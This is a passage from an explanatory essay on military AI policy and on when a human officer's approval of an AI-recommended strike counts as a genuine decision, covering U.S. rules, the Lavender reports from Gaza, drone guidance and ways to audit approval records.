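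The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties when their forces use AI, and requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a related Pentagon policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers have less say over how the military uses their models, it is harder to hold them responsible for the results, and more of the responsibility belongs to commanders.

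Congress may not settle what "appropriate" means either. A Senate defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

It is also unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

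International rules are further away. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 had pressed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the process requires every member to agree. The countries decided to spend two more years on proposals that may not be binding, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

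### When does an approval count as a decision?

Rules about weapons, such as the Pentagon's directive, may not cover software that only recommends targets, because they don't apply to systems that aren't weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz sees the main danger less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

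In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The accounts differ on whether the approvals were real decisions. For an approval to count as a decision, the officer would need at least time, information and authority.

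Mother Jones reported that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. If there were 200,000, that is about 245 a day. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could review a day's targets in under an hour and a half. Spending half an hour on each would take about 15 officers working eight-hour shifts. Not all of these targets led to strikes, so fewer officers may have been needed. An army that can afford a bombing campaign can probably afford 15 more analysts a day, so a 20-second review would be a choice about staffing and speed.

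Some decisions leave less room for choice. Mother Jones also reported that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to control the last 500 metres of their approach, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The operator has chosen the target, but if a child walks up to the target during those seconds, she did not take the child into account when she chose it. Artillery crews have always faced the same problem, since they cannot recall a shell.

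The officer needs evidence the program has not already used. If she sees only the program's label and the phone records behind it, her agreement adds little, just as a doctor adds little by looking at the same image as her software. She also has to know who else is in the building, what the attack is meant to achieve, and how often the program is wrong about this kind of target. Its error rate could be 10 per cent overall but much higher for people who share a phone with a militant.

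The officer must have the authority to refuse a strike without damaging her career and to ask for more time. The strike must not go ahead if she fails to respond. An officer who can refuse in theory but has to meet a daily quota does not have this authority.

Records can show whether these conditions hold in practice. Suppose the program is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and a careful officer would catch half of those errors. She should then refuse about 5 targets in every 100, and the chance that she would approve all 100 is about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). An officer who has approved hundreds in a row is therefore either working with a much better program or not checking carefully. Armies could also test officers by adding false targets to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays.

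If the records show that officers approve almost every target, an inquiry into a wrongful death should examine the commander as well as the officer who gave the approval. She set the quota and the number of staff, which determined how much checking each target would get, and she could have foreseen that officers with 20 seconds per target would approve almost all of them.
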